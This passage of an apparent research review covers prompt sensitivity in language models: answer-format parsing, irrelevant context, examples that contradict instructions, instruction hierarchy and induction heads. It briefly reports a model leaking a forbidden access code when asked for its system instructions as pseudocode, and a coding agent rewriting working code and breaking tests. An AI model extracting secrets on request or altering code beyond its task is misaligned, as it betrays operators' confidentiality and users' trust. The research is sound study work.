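The judge also misses errors that would break a strict program, because it was told to ignore any explanation and look only at the final answer. A reply of "I have chosen option B" gets full marks if B is right, but a program that expects a single letter would reject it. The results are good evidence that templates change the content of answers less than people had thought. They are also evidence that templates change the form, because otherwise the two scoring methods would have agreed more often.

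Model judges add some variation. On ARC-Challenge, the deviation across templates for Gemini 2.0 Flash's replies was 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged them and 2.0 points when Gemini did. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested judges that pick the better of two responses, using two equivalent wordings of the judge's instructions. GPT-4o mini picked the same response under both wordings on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 7. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and comparing two responses is harder than checking one against a known answer.

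### Measuring parse rate separately

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, recorded parse rate and accuracy side by side. The study put questions from seven benchmarks into five wrappers, which are templates that leave the question alone but ask for a different form of answer. One asked for plain text, one for strict JSON, one for named fields, one for named fields between delimiters, and one for some reasoning followed by the answer. For each model and benchmark, Mehta subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest, and did the same for the parse rate. These are the averages over the benchmarks:

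| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of parse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4, a Microsoft model from 2024, did worst with JSON. The wrapper told it not to use Markdown, but 85% of its outputs began with a Markdown code fence. The software could read only 2.8% of the answers, and overall accuracy was 0.7%. Accuracy among the parsed answers was therefore 25%, but so few parsed that this figure is almost no guide to the other 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model, had the same fault in Verma's study.

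Across combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper, accuracy and parse rate had a correlation of 0.825. After allowing for differences between models, benchmarks and wrappers, Mehta found that each extra point of parse rate went with 0.82 points of accuracy. This is roughly what the product formula predicts, because a newly readable answer raises the score only if it is right. The regression confirms that parse failures lowered accuracy, but it doesn't show what caused the failures.

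The 2.4-point gap between Qwen2.5 72B's highest and lowest scores can't come from parsing, since its parse rate hardly moved. Part of the gap may be noise, because models often gave different answers when the same prompt ran several times, and that variation alone can produce a gap among five scores.

The study capped outputs at 24 tokens, which leaves little room for an answer when the wrapper asks for reasoning first, so some failures may be answers that the cap cut off. The wrappers differ in their instructions, not their examples, so the table measures how well models follow format instructions rather than how much they copy from examples.

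*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) includes a similar check on six models, including Qwen3-32B (2025). The models had to put their answers to mathematics problems in a box, as in Cheng's experiments. Besides accuracy, the study counted answers without a box and outputs that echoed the prompt's template. The count of echoes is one of the few direct counts of copying in this literature. Echoes were very rare with the original prompt on at least three of the models.

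Qwen3-32B got 51.4% right with a prompt in its chat format, compared with 34.8% with the wording that did best on four of the other models. The study's main experiments change which of a model's layers run and in what order. The check was meant to keep a change that only fixed the format from being mistaken for better reasoning.

### Measurements that don't parse text

Some researchers avoid the dispute by looking inside the model. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) combined 500 questions from each dataset with a standard template and twelve variations. For each variation it compared the probability of an answer, $\pi$, with the probability under the standard template. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes at a given layer. If a new template shifts that state by $\Delta\mathbf{h}$, then for small shifts:

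$$|\Delta \log \pi| \lesssim \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi\| \cdot \|\Delta \mathbf{h}\|$$

The first factor on the right is how strongly the answer's probability reacts to a shift, and the second is the size of the shift. In later layers the reaction weakened but the shift grew, so their product did not fall close to zero. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that equivalent templates give equal probabilities, but it also doesn't prove that the probabilities differ by much, because it only sets an upper limit on the difference.

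*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) makes even smaller changes, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS" or a single colon with a double one, and measures how they affect the way a question's words interact inside the model.

Another way to avoid the problem is to score outputs by what they do. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) gives models the same theory in two layouts, has them turn it into programs, and compares the programs by running them on fixed numbers. The paper acknowledges that rigid answer extraction can inflate sensitivity. But it also cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that word choice alone changed output quality, so better scoring hasn't ended the debate.

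Some recent reviews still rely on the older evidence. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) calls prompt sensitivity well documented, but its figures come from 2024 papers that predate the objection about scoring. One of these figures is a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B Chat. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) points out that neither Sclar's team nor He's varied the number of instructions or the length of the context along with the layout, although real prompts differ in all three.

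### One irrelevant sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, whereas layout experiments leave the information in the prompt unchanged. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the question is how much she spends in a year. The added sentence says her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, correctly answered $48 without the added sentence but answered $96 with it. Under a different prompting method, with the sentence still included, it used ten months as the life of the soap and answered $960.

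With one worked demonstration in the prompt, adding sentences to the problems lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 72.4%. The starting figure is high partly because the researchers chose 100 problems that at least one of their methods could solve. They tested about 40 variations of each problem, with different added sentences. Codex solved every variation of only 6% of the problems.

In this experiment, irrelevant sentences did the most harm when they looked as if they might belong in the problem. Accuracy was 63% when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 81% when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size. Sentences that mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem also lowered accuracy more than sentences about strangers.

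Using four demonstrations instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 60% to 66%, but it did not protect the model from irrelevant sentences. On the longer problems that contained one, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.8% to 69.4%.

Irrelevant text inside a demonstration could even help. Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence about peaches to a sample problem about apples and left the worked answer unchanged, which showed the model how to ignore such a sentence. Accuracy on the problems with irrelevant sentences rose from 72.4% to 76.8%.

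### Filling the context with documents

In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) used far more irrelevant text. They took problems from the same arithmetic benchmark and added Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles until the prompt filled up to 90% of the model's context window, the most text it can take in. They also tried three smaller additions: an odd instruction such as "Add the name of a color before every adjective", harmless details about the people in the problem, and both together.

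| Addition to the problem | Average loss in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant documents | 55.9 points |
| Odd instruction | 8.5 points |
| Related but unnecessary details | 7.0 points |
| Odd instruction and details | 12.9 points |

The paper calls these percentage differences in the number of correct answers, but they are evidently percentage points, because each test had 56 problems and the results for individual models are nearly all multiples of 1/56. One problem is therefore worth 1.8 points, so the small differences between models mean little.

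Thirteen models were tested, but only ten received the long documents, because access to Anthropic's Claude models was limited. GPT-4o lost 62.5 points, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out long working before it answers), lost 3.6. Larger size did not clearly reduce the loss, since Gemma 2 27B lost 84 points and the smaller Gemma 2 9B lost 43.

These losses reflect more than irrelevance. The problem came before the documents, so the model had to answer a question from far back in the context. The prompt also introduced the documents as "some context you may find useful", which was false. The amount of text depended on the size of the context window, so models with larger windows were given more of it.

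Part of the loss came from outputs that contained no answer. These made up about 30% of outputs with the long documents, compared with 1% or 2% with the other additions. Llama 3.1 8B never answered when given the long documents. Asked how many apps somebody had on a tablet, one model wrote about an American military medal and then the International Date Line. It had continued producing encyclopedia text, a formatting anomaly in which irrelevant material determined the form of the output.

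The other misformatted replies don't appear in the scores. The prompt asked for the final number after four hash signs, and the models often did not comply. Chatziveroglou and colleagues read all 2,912 replies themselves and credited the answers their software had missed, but do not report how many.

### When more relevant examples hurt

Examples from the right task can also do harm. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to sort software requirements into those that specify what a program should do and those that specify qualities such as security. They increased the number of examples from none to 160, choosing the ones that shared the most distinctive words with the requirement being sorted.

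On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B performed best with roughly 5 to 20 examples, then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, got worse from the start, and with more than 20 examples it either gave every requirement the same label or seemed to guess. These outputs pass any format check because the labels are permitted, even though they no longer depend on the input.

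The study contains no irrelevant examples for comparison, so its results are about the number of examples. They suggest, though, that replacing a spurious example with many relevant ones could cause problems of its own.

Reasoning models may be more sensitive to examples than earlier models. In *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that few-shot prompting usually helps ordinary models but can make reasoning models worse. They split the models' reasoning into steps and graphed which steps supported or contradicted one another. The prompting style substantially changed the shape of this graph, which was strongly related to accuracy. An example can therefore affect how a reasoning model works through a problem as well as how it presents the answer, as with the misapplied method in *From Harm to Help*.

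Some evidence suggests that examples can help. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, the prompt wording labelled "oneshot" did best on four of the six models. That test required a boxed answer, so an example may have helped mainly by showing how to box the answer.

### Irrelevant text that does little harm

Some irrelevant text has no measurable effect. In one test, Hua and colleagues put sentences such as "Channel your inner detective" in front of factual questions. For 88% of the questions that people checked, GPT-4.1 mini was either right on all twelve versions or wrong on all twelve, including one version with no added sentence. In the MIT experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall when the addition was only an odd instruction or a few unnecessary details, but it lost most of its accuracy with the long documents.

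The unwanted text occasionally improved the answer. One problem said that a man walked 4 miles on Monday, six times as far on Tuesday, and 41 miles in all by the end of Wednesday. A model had answered that he walked 11 miles on Wednesday. When told to end every sentence with an exclamation mark, it wrote out its working and got the correct answer, 13. The mention of sentences seems to have been enough to make the model explain its steps. The headings with random nouns that improved translations in 2024 may have helped in a similar way, through the form they gave the prompt rather than their meaning.

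### Which studies counted formatting errors

A large loss of accuracy is not in itself evidence of a formatting problem, so it matters what each study recorded:

| Study | What changed | What the results count |
|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Separators, capitals, numbering | Accuracy, and in a further analysis the share of valid answers |
| He and colleagues | Notation of the whole prompt | Task scores and identical answers |
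| Su and colleagues | Character between examples | Accuracy |
| Hua and colleagues | Wording and requested answer form | Accuracy, with the judge ignoring form |
| Mehta | Requested answer form | Accuracy and parse rate |
| *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* | Wording of the prompt | Accuracy, missing boxes and echoed templates |
| Shi and colleagues | One added sentence | Accuracy |
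| Chatziveroglou and colleagues | Added documents, details or instructions | Accuracy after correction by hand, and missing answers |
| Tang, Tuncel and colleagues | Number of relevant examples | F1 score |

None of these experiments used demonstrations that consistently showed one output format while the instruction asked for another, as the invoice prompt does.

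## When examples contradict an explicit instruction, which does the model follow?

The invoice prompt specifies year-first dates but includes a record with slashes. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, built conversations around a simpler version of this conflict and counted how many contrary examples it took before a model stopped following the instruction. The count ranged from one to more than fifty, depending on the model.

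### Conversations with planted replies

Each test conversation has four parts:

1. The system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant."
2. The user's first message contains an instruction, such as to answer "USA" to every question in the conversation, followed by a factual question.
3. Next come N turns in which the researchers have written the assistant's replies themselves. Every planted reply breaks the instruction in the same way, for example by answering "EU".
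4. The user asks a new question, and the model writes its own reply.

N took twelve values between 1 and 50. The researchers ran 35 sets of questions at each value, for a total of 420 trials for each model and instruction. The model always output its most probable token.

Five of the instructions were *fixed-output*, meaning the model had to repeat one word or sentence whatever the question was. Besides "USA" against "EU", the researchers tested "The earth is round" against "The earth is flat" and "I love being helpful" against "I hate being helpful", with either sentence in each pair serving as the instruction. Another eight were *task-based* and needed a full reply. The user might ask for each question to be translated into Russian when the planted replies were in French, or ask for JavaScript when the planted replies were in Python. Other task-based instructions set a casual style against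 a formal one, or required the model to express that it liked or disliked being helpful.

A reply scored 1 if it followed the instruction and 0 if it followed the planted pattern. For fixed outputs, a program checked for an exact match, ignoring spaces and punctuation. For the tasks, the researchers used language detection, simple rules for recognising code, and a second language model that judged style and preferences. They excluded replies that the second model classified as ambiguous, so a reply that mixed casual and formal writing did not lower a model's score, even though the mixture would be a formatting anomaly.

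### Results by model

For each model, Camassa and Shiller reported the average share of replies that followed the instruction, and the transition point, which is the first tested N at which that share was 50% or lower:

| Model | Fixed-output average | Transition point | Task-based average | Transition point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
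| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

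These figures come from the paper's first version (May 2026), which is not fully consistent. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, a second table lists a fixed-output average of 17% and a transition point of 2. Camassa and Shiller also write that six models were still above 50% after three planted turns, but the table above implies four.

The averages are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often an instruction will fail in practice. Half of the twelve values of N are 8 or lower. A model that always followed the instruction up to N = 8 and never above it would average 50%, even though it would fail at 42 of the 50 possible lengths.

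Larger or more capable models did not reliably do better. Qwen3 235B did worse than Qwen3 30B in both kinds of test. In the fixed-output tests, the models' averages had no significant correlation with their scores on GPQA or on IFBench, a test of instruction-following. In the task-based tests, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, just short of significance. With only 13 models, a moderate relationship would be easy to miss.

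Training seems to matter more. Camassa and Shiller tested OLMo 3.1 32B after each of its three stages of training as an assistant. After the first stage, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, it followed fixed-output instructions 43% of the time at N = 1. After the second, which teaches it to prefer the better of two answers, it did so 85% of the time. The third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made no difference. But the gain from the second stage disappeared as the planted turns accumulated, and by N = 16 the model followed the pattern every time, whichever stage it had reached. The researchers had no firm explanation for the strength of the two Llama models.

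### Repetition and distance

Each planted turn adds a contrary example and also pushes the instruction further back in the conversation. Models can follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, even without contrary examples. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, accuracy in following a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns.

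The loss can be much steeper when a later message asks for something else. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave Gemma 4 31B a system prompt that required English and a final message that asked for French. The model kept to English 62% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two, and never when there were eight.

Distance can't explain why four models dropped to 50% or below after a single planted turn. It may explain part of the decline in the Claude and Llama models, which came after many turns. Replacing the contrary replies with unrelated ones of the same length could separate the two causes.

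### Varied answers are harder to override

Eleven of the 13 models followed the instruction more often in the task-based tests than in the fixed-output ones. The two obvious explanations are that the tasks require the model to do something with the question and that the replies differ from turn to turn.

Camassa and Shiller ran two follow-up tests on three models to find out which explanation was right. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while the planted replies were always "economics". This requires attention to the question but only a one-word answer. In the other, the model had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal, while the planted replies were about geography, or the reverse. These replies vary but have nothing to do with the question. The average shares that followed the instruction were:

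| Test | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word ("USA") | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One-word classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Random facts, two versions | 40% and 42% | 79% and 94% | 51% and 73% |
| Task-based average | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Varied replies helped Gemma and GPT-5.2 a lot, but having to read the question made little difference. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety is the main source of resistance. They suggest that a repeated single word gives the parts of the network that copy tokens an especially clear signal.

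This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, falling from 99% with a fixed word to 51% and 73% with random facts. The random facts were also longer than the one-word answers, so the test can't separate the effect of variety from that of length.

An invoice record falls between the two kinds of output. Its braces and field names stay the same from record to record, while the numbers and dates change. If patterns are hard to override because the same tokens repeat, an instruction should be less effective at removing an unwanted `status` field than an unwanted writing style. Neither the main tests nor the follow-ups included structured records.

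### Instructions that match trained values

Models followed some instructions more often than others. Averaged over all models and values of N, they followed the instruction to answer "I love being helpful" 32% of the time and "I hate being helpful" 18% of the time. For "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat", the figures were 33% and 23%.

Most of this difference came from a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the agreeable or true instructions 87% of the time and the others 6% of the time, so its overall average of 49% is far from its rate on either kind. The gap was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.2, but close to zero for most of the other models.

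In each pair, the planted replies are the reverse of the instruction. For example, if the instruction is to say that the earth is round, the replies say that it is flat. A model that follows this instruction may do so because the instruction is true or because the pattern is false, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The effect was also less consistent in longer replies. When models had to work an opinion about being helpful into their answers, GPT-5.2 followed the positive instruction 48 points more often than the negative one, but Kimi K2 followed the negative one 51 points more often.

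### Reasoning before answering

Letting the model reason before it replied helped considerably in the two models tested:

| Model | Fixed-output | Task-based |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes 4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes 4 70B, reasoning | 68% | 60% |

The remaining failures were of more than one kind. Camassa and Shiller printed three samples of Hermes's reasoning. In one, the user had asked for Russian, but 43 planted turns were in French. The reasoning identified the contradiction and concluded that the user had probably meant French, and the model answered in French. A person might conclude the same after seeing 43 French replies pass without complaint.

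In another sample, with "EU" as the pattern, Hermes's reasoning correctly identified the earlier replies as mistakes and concluded that it should answer "USA" from then on, but it then answered "EU". The paper doesn't report how often the output contradicted the reasoning in this way.

Kariyappa and Suh found the same kind of failure, which they call response realization failure, when two instructions conflict. They read the reasoning of three models and sorted the failures by whether the model had missed an instruction, given priority to the wrong one, or decided correctly but not acted on it. In one case, a system prompt forbade revealing an access code, and the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but included it in the pseudocode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed such safety tests modestly more often as the conversation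 grew longer, and most of its failures were response realization failures. A program could catch these by checking the final output, but not by checking the reasoning alone.

### Telling the model that the replies were planted

Perhaps models follow the pattern because they mistake the planted replies for their own choices. Camassa and Shiller tested this by adding a warning to the user's instruction, which said that some of the assistant's replies would be hardcoded and that the model should take care to follow the instruction once this stopped. They tried this only with "USA" against "EU", on six models, with random sampling and 15 trials at each N.

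| Model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

The average gain of 8 points was not statistically significant because Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute this drop to noise in a small sample, but it is too large for that, even with only 15 trials. The warning contained the unwanted answer, "EU", and Llama may have treated the mention as part of the instruction. For the other five models, the warning reduced the problem but did not remove it.

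### Can models predict which they will follow?

In a further test, the researchers asked models just before the final question whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. Across the five fixed-output instructions, 83.5% of these predictions were correct. Models followed the pattern in 73% of these trials, so their predictions were only 10.5 percentage points more accurate than always predicting "pattern".

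Models predicted in 14% of trials that they would follow the instruction, but they followed it in 27%. Llama 3.3 had the largest gap. It also predicted this in 14% of trials but followed the instruction in 93%.

Asking for a prediction also changed what some models did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction 41% of the time without the question and 14% with it, while GPT-5.2 went from 10% to 33%. Asking a model whether it will copy an example is therefore an unreliable way to find out. The prediction stays in the context, so it may reinforce either the instruction or the pattern in the examples.

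### Coding agents that follow the written rule

Coding agents usually follow the written instruction when the existing code contradicts it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects, each with several modules of working code and an instruction file that an agent reads at the start of every session. The file asked for one set of conventions and the code consistently used another. For example, the file might ask for status messages with `print` where every module used `logging`. The projects covered 16 kinds of convention, each in both directions, so that an agent's own preferences could not decide the overall result.

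Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex also changed working code to fit the file, and 17 of those runs broke the project's original tests.

Xu and Wu repeated the runs after adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file. It told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where documentation and code disagree, and to report each disagreement. The agents now followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and neither rewrote any existing code. The project's file and code had not changed, so the agents must already have been able to recognise the pattern in the code in the earlier runs.

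Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, that agents followed the written standard in all 39 trials in which it contradicted the code, even when the standard prescribed worse code. They had not planned this comparison, but Xu and Wu's larger experiment supports their result.

### Why did the pattern win in one setting and lose in the other?

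Xu and Wu explain this by the role of each text. The agent software sends the instruction file in a user message and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that a command in a web page or file can't redirect an agent. The effect of the added sentence fits this explanation, because that sentence also arrived as an instruction.

Role can't be the whole explanation, though. In the ranking that Kariyappa and Suh describe, conversation history also comes below the user's instructions, so the user's request for "USA" should have overridden the planted "EU" replies too.

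Unlike code in another file, the planted replies appear to be the model's own. They also come in the same position in the conversation as its next reply, so the model only has to write the same thing again to continue the pattern. With code from another file, the agent has to adapt it to a new feature.

Repetition probably matters less than one might expect. The projects had three to eight modules that all used the same convention, but the agents still followed the file. Some of Camassa and Shiller's models stopped following the instruction after one reply.

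A single contrary sentence can override an explicit instruction even when it isn't one of the model's own replies. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and measured how it would complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word, here "letter", from 0% to 59%. Adding an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made the model prefer "mouse" again. That sentence agreed with the model's training, since "mouse" was already the natural completion. With no redefinition in the prompt, such sentences hardly changed the probabilities.

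Xu and Wu also tested newer models inside agent software, which may explain some of the difference between the two main studies' results. A direct test would show the same model the same contrary examples twice, once as its own earlier replies and once as tool output.

### When two written instructions disagree

The invoice company might also give two conflicting instructions, such as year-first dates in the system prompt and day-first dates in the user's message. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six formatting conflicts like this, including English versus French, capitals versus lower case, and at least 300 words versus fewer than 50. They put the instruction that should take priority in the system prompt and the other in the user's message.

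When given a single instruction, the six models, all from 2024 or earlier, obeyed it 75% to 91% of the time. When two instructions conflicted, the models obeyed the priority instruction alone in only 10% to 46% of replies on average. The highest rate for any one arrangement was 64%, for GPT-4o with short prompts and an added line saying that the system instruction must always be followed. Some of the remaining replies satisfied neither instruction, such as those in mixed case. The experiment contained no examples, so a model can break a format rule when instructions conflict even if it has nothing to copy.

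Later work suggests that putting an instruction in the system prompt still protects it less than the prompt's rank implies. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open models on tasks that included output formats, varying how each instruction reached the model but not its wording. In one trial, instructions from five sources each specified a different style for field names, and Qwen3-8B used the style specified in a tool result.

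When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, the range was only 23% to 63%. In most conflicts between an operator's rule at the start of the system prompt and a later line, every Qwen model followed the later line. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank the system prompt highest, followed the rule in 63% and 76% of these conflicts. In format tasks, gpt-oss followed the rule 11 to 14 percentage points more often when it came in its real role (which OpenAI's format calls "developer") than when the same words came in a labelled user message. Role therefore affects format, but how much depends on the model's training, and the order of the text can matter more.

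### Does the model mention the conflict?

When a model follows the wrong source, a reply that mentions the conflict at least gives the user a chance to correct it. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for phrases that flag or hedge a conflict and found them in at most 2.9% of replies from any model. They note that *ConInstruct*, a benchmark of conflicting constraints within one message, had a similar result. In *Control Illusion*, the share of such replies ranged from 0.1% to 20%, and even when GPT-4o acknowledged a conflict, it obeyed the priority instruction only about half the time.

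Claude Code mentioned the disagreement in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86% of its choices in those runs followed the outdated file. Codex mentioned it in 2 of 80 runs. With the added sentence asking for a report, both coding agents listed the conflicts they had found in all 160 runs.

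## Which parts of the network do the copying?

Research on the parts of the network that copy tokens is mostly about attention heads. Camassa and Shiller used this research to explain why one-word patterns are hard to override.

Researchers call the list of numbers at each position the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. A head sets the weight $\alpha_p$ of position $p$ by comparing the list there with the current one. The weights add up to 1, and the head adds a weighted sum to the current list:

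$$o = \sum_p \alpha_p v_p$$

Here $v_p$ is the information the head takes from position $p$. After the last layer, the model converts the list into logits, so a head can raise a token's logit by adding the right numbers to the list. To find out what a head contributes, researchers often set its output to zero, which is a form of ablation.

### How an induction head copies

An induction head raises the logit of whatever came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. It depends on a second head in an earlier layer, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain. Take the field name `invoice_number` from the invoice prompt, and suppose the model reads it as two tokens, `invoice` and `_number`. The copying then has three steps:

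1. While the model reads the old record, a previous-token head copies information from `invoice` to the next position. The list at `_number` now also shows that `invoice` came just before it.
2. Later the model writes `invoice` in the new record and has to choose the next token. The induction head compares the current token with the "came just before" information at earlier positions. The old `_number` matches, so it gets a high weight.
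3. The induction head copies the identity of `_number` to the current position, which raises the logit of `_number`.

The two heads have to be in different layers, because the list at `_number` contains no information about `invoice` until the previous-token head adds it. Olsson's team found no induction heads in one-layer models. Two layers are enough, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a two-layer network with only one head per layer that learned the mechanism from pairs of items and labels.

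Copying the field name is useful here, but the same steps can produce the incorrect value "paid". Once the model has written `status`, it can copy the colon, quotation mark and "paid" that follow `status` in the old record. The colon and quotation mark follow several field names, so a head that matched only on them would also give weight to "1874" and "03". Some induction heads match on more than one preceding token, which would distinguish "paid" from the other values.

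### Inexact matches

This still doesn't explain why the model starts a `status` field. In the old record, the comma before `status` comes after 210.00, but the total in the new record is 96.50. If the last token before the comma is "00" in one record and "50" in the other, an exact match on that token fails, so the model needs a looser match, such as "the end of the total".

In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found attention heads that match similar text as well as identical text. They wrote lines that each followed one of four templates and ended with a colon and the template's number as a label. "January bird" and "April fish" follow the same template, a month and an animal, while "grey bird" follows another. At the colon after "January bird", one head attended more to the label of "April fish" than to that of "grey bird", although "grey bird" shares a word with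 the current line. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct labels.

This head also passes the strict test for an induction head, which uses a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. Because the tokens are random, a head can predict the second copy only from the first. Another head that passes the test helps translate between English, French and German by attending to the matching word in the earlier language.

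The evidence is stronger for small models than for large ones. The researchers measured in-context learning as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In small models made only of attention heads, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of that improvement. They did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence is mostly correlational.

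They also found that after a model developed induction heads, it became worse at predicting a token that broke an earlier pattern. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter", and the model became worse at predicting "Potter". An unwanted demonstration leads the model to expect the wrong token in the same way.

In larger models, exact copying can also depend on the surrounding words. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) blocked attention from the words around a name to the name itself, while leaving every other route open. This often stopped the model from copying the name's exact tokens. One or two layers of attention were enough for the surrounding words to pick up the necessary information.

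*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes other heads, called copy-suppression heads, that lower the scores of repeated text and often counteract induction heads. How much a model copies therefore depends on the balance between the two types of head.

### Contextual entrainment

Induction needs a cue, a token that the model has seen before and now meets again. In the experiments by Niu and colleagues, the logit of the random word "Promotion" rose without one, simply because the word appeared earlier in the context. They call this contextual entrainment. They tested it in four settings, shown here with the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", to which the right answer is "orange":

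| Setting | Text before the question | Token that gains |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

False statements had a larger effect than true ones, so meaning affects the size of the increase but isn't needed for it to occur. In the irrelevant and random settings, the logit of the right answer also fell slightly in four of the five models.

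The random setting is the clearest evidence that entrainment differs from induction. In the related and counterfactual examples, the word "are" comes before both the colour of the banana and the missing answer, so an induction head could match on it and add to the effect.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the cue more directly by removing the earlier matching token while keeping the candidate for copying and its position the same. Copying became weaker but did not stop. The same heads could copy with or without a cue, so "induction" and "entrainment" are better understood as two behaviours than as two separate groups of heads.

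### Finding the heads with a mask

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers, and heads can affect one another. Testing them one at a time could miss a group that works together, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. Niu and colleagues therefore used a learnable mask, a set of on/off switches that a program adjusts together:

1. Every head gets an adjustable number, which determines the probability that the head is off.
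2. On each run, the program adds random noise to the numbers and rounds the results to "on" or "off". It sets the output of every "off" head to zero.
3. It measures the logit margin, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of the distracting token.
4. It adjusts the numbers to widen the margin while keeping as many heads on as possible. Rounding has no useful slope to follow, so the program calculates the adjustment as though it had used the unrounded values.

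In simplified form, the program minimises

$$\text{loss} = -M_{\text{off}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

where $M_{\text{off}}$ is the margin with the chosen heads off, $p_i$ is the probability that head $i$ is off, $N$ is the number of heads, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for switching off more of them.

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. These are the averages on test questions that the search had not used:

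| | All heads on, no distractor | All heads on, distractor | 36 heads off, no distractor | 36 heads off, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of correct token | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of distracting token | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Margin | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
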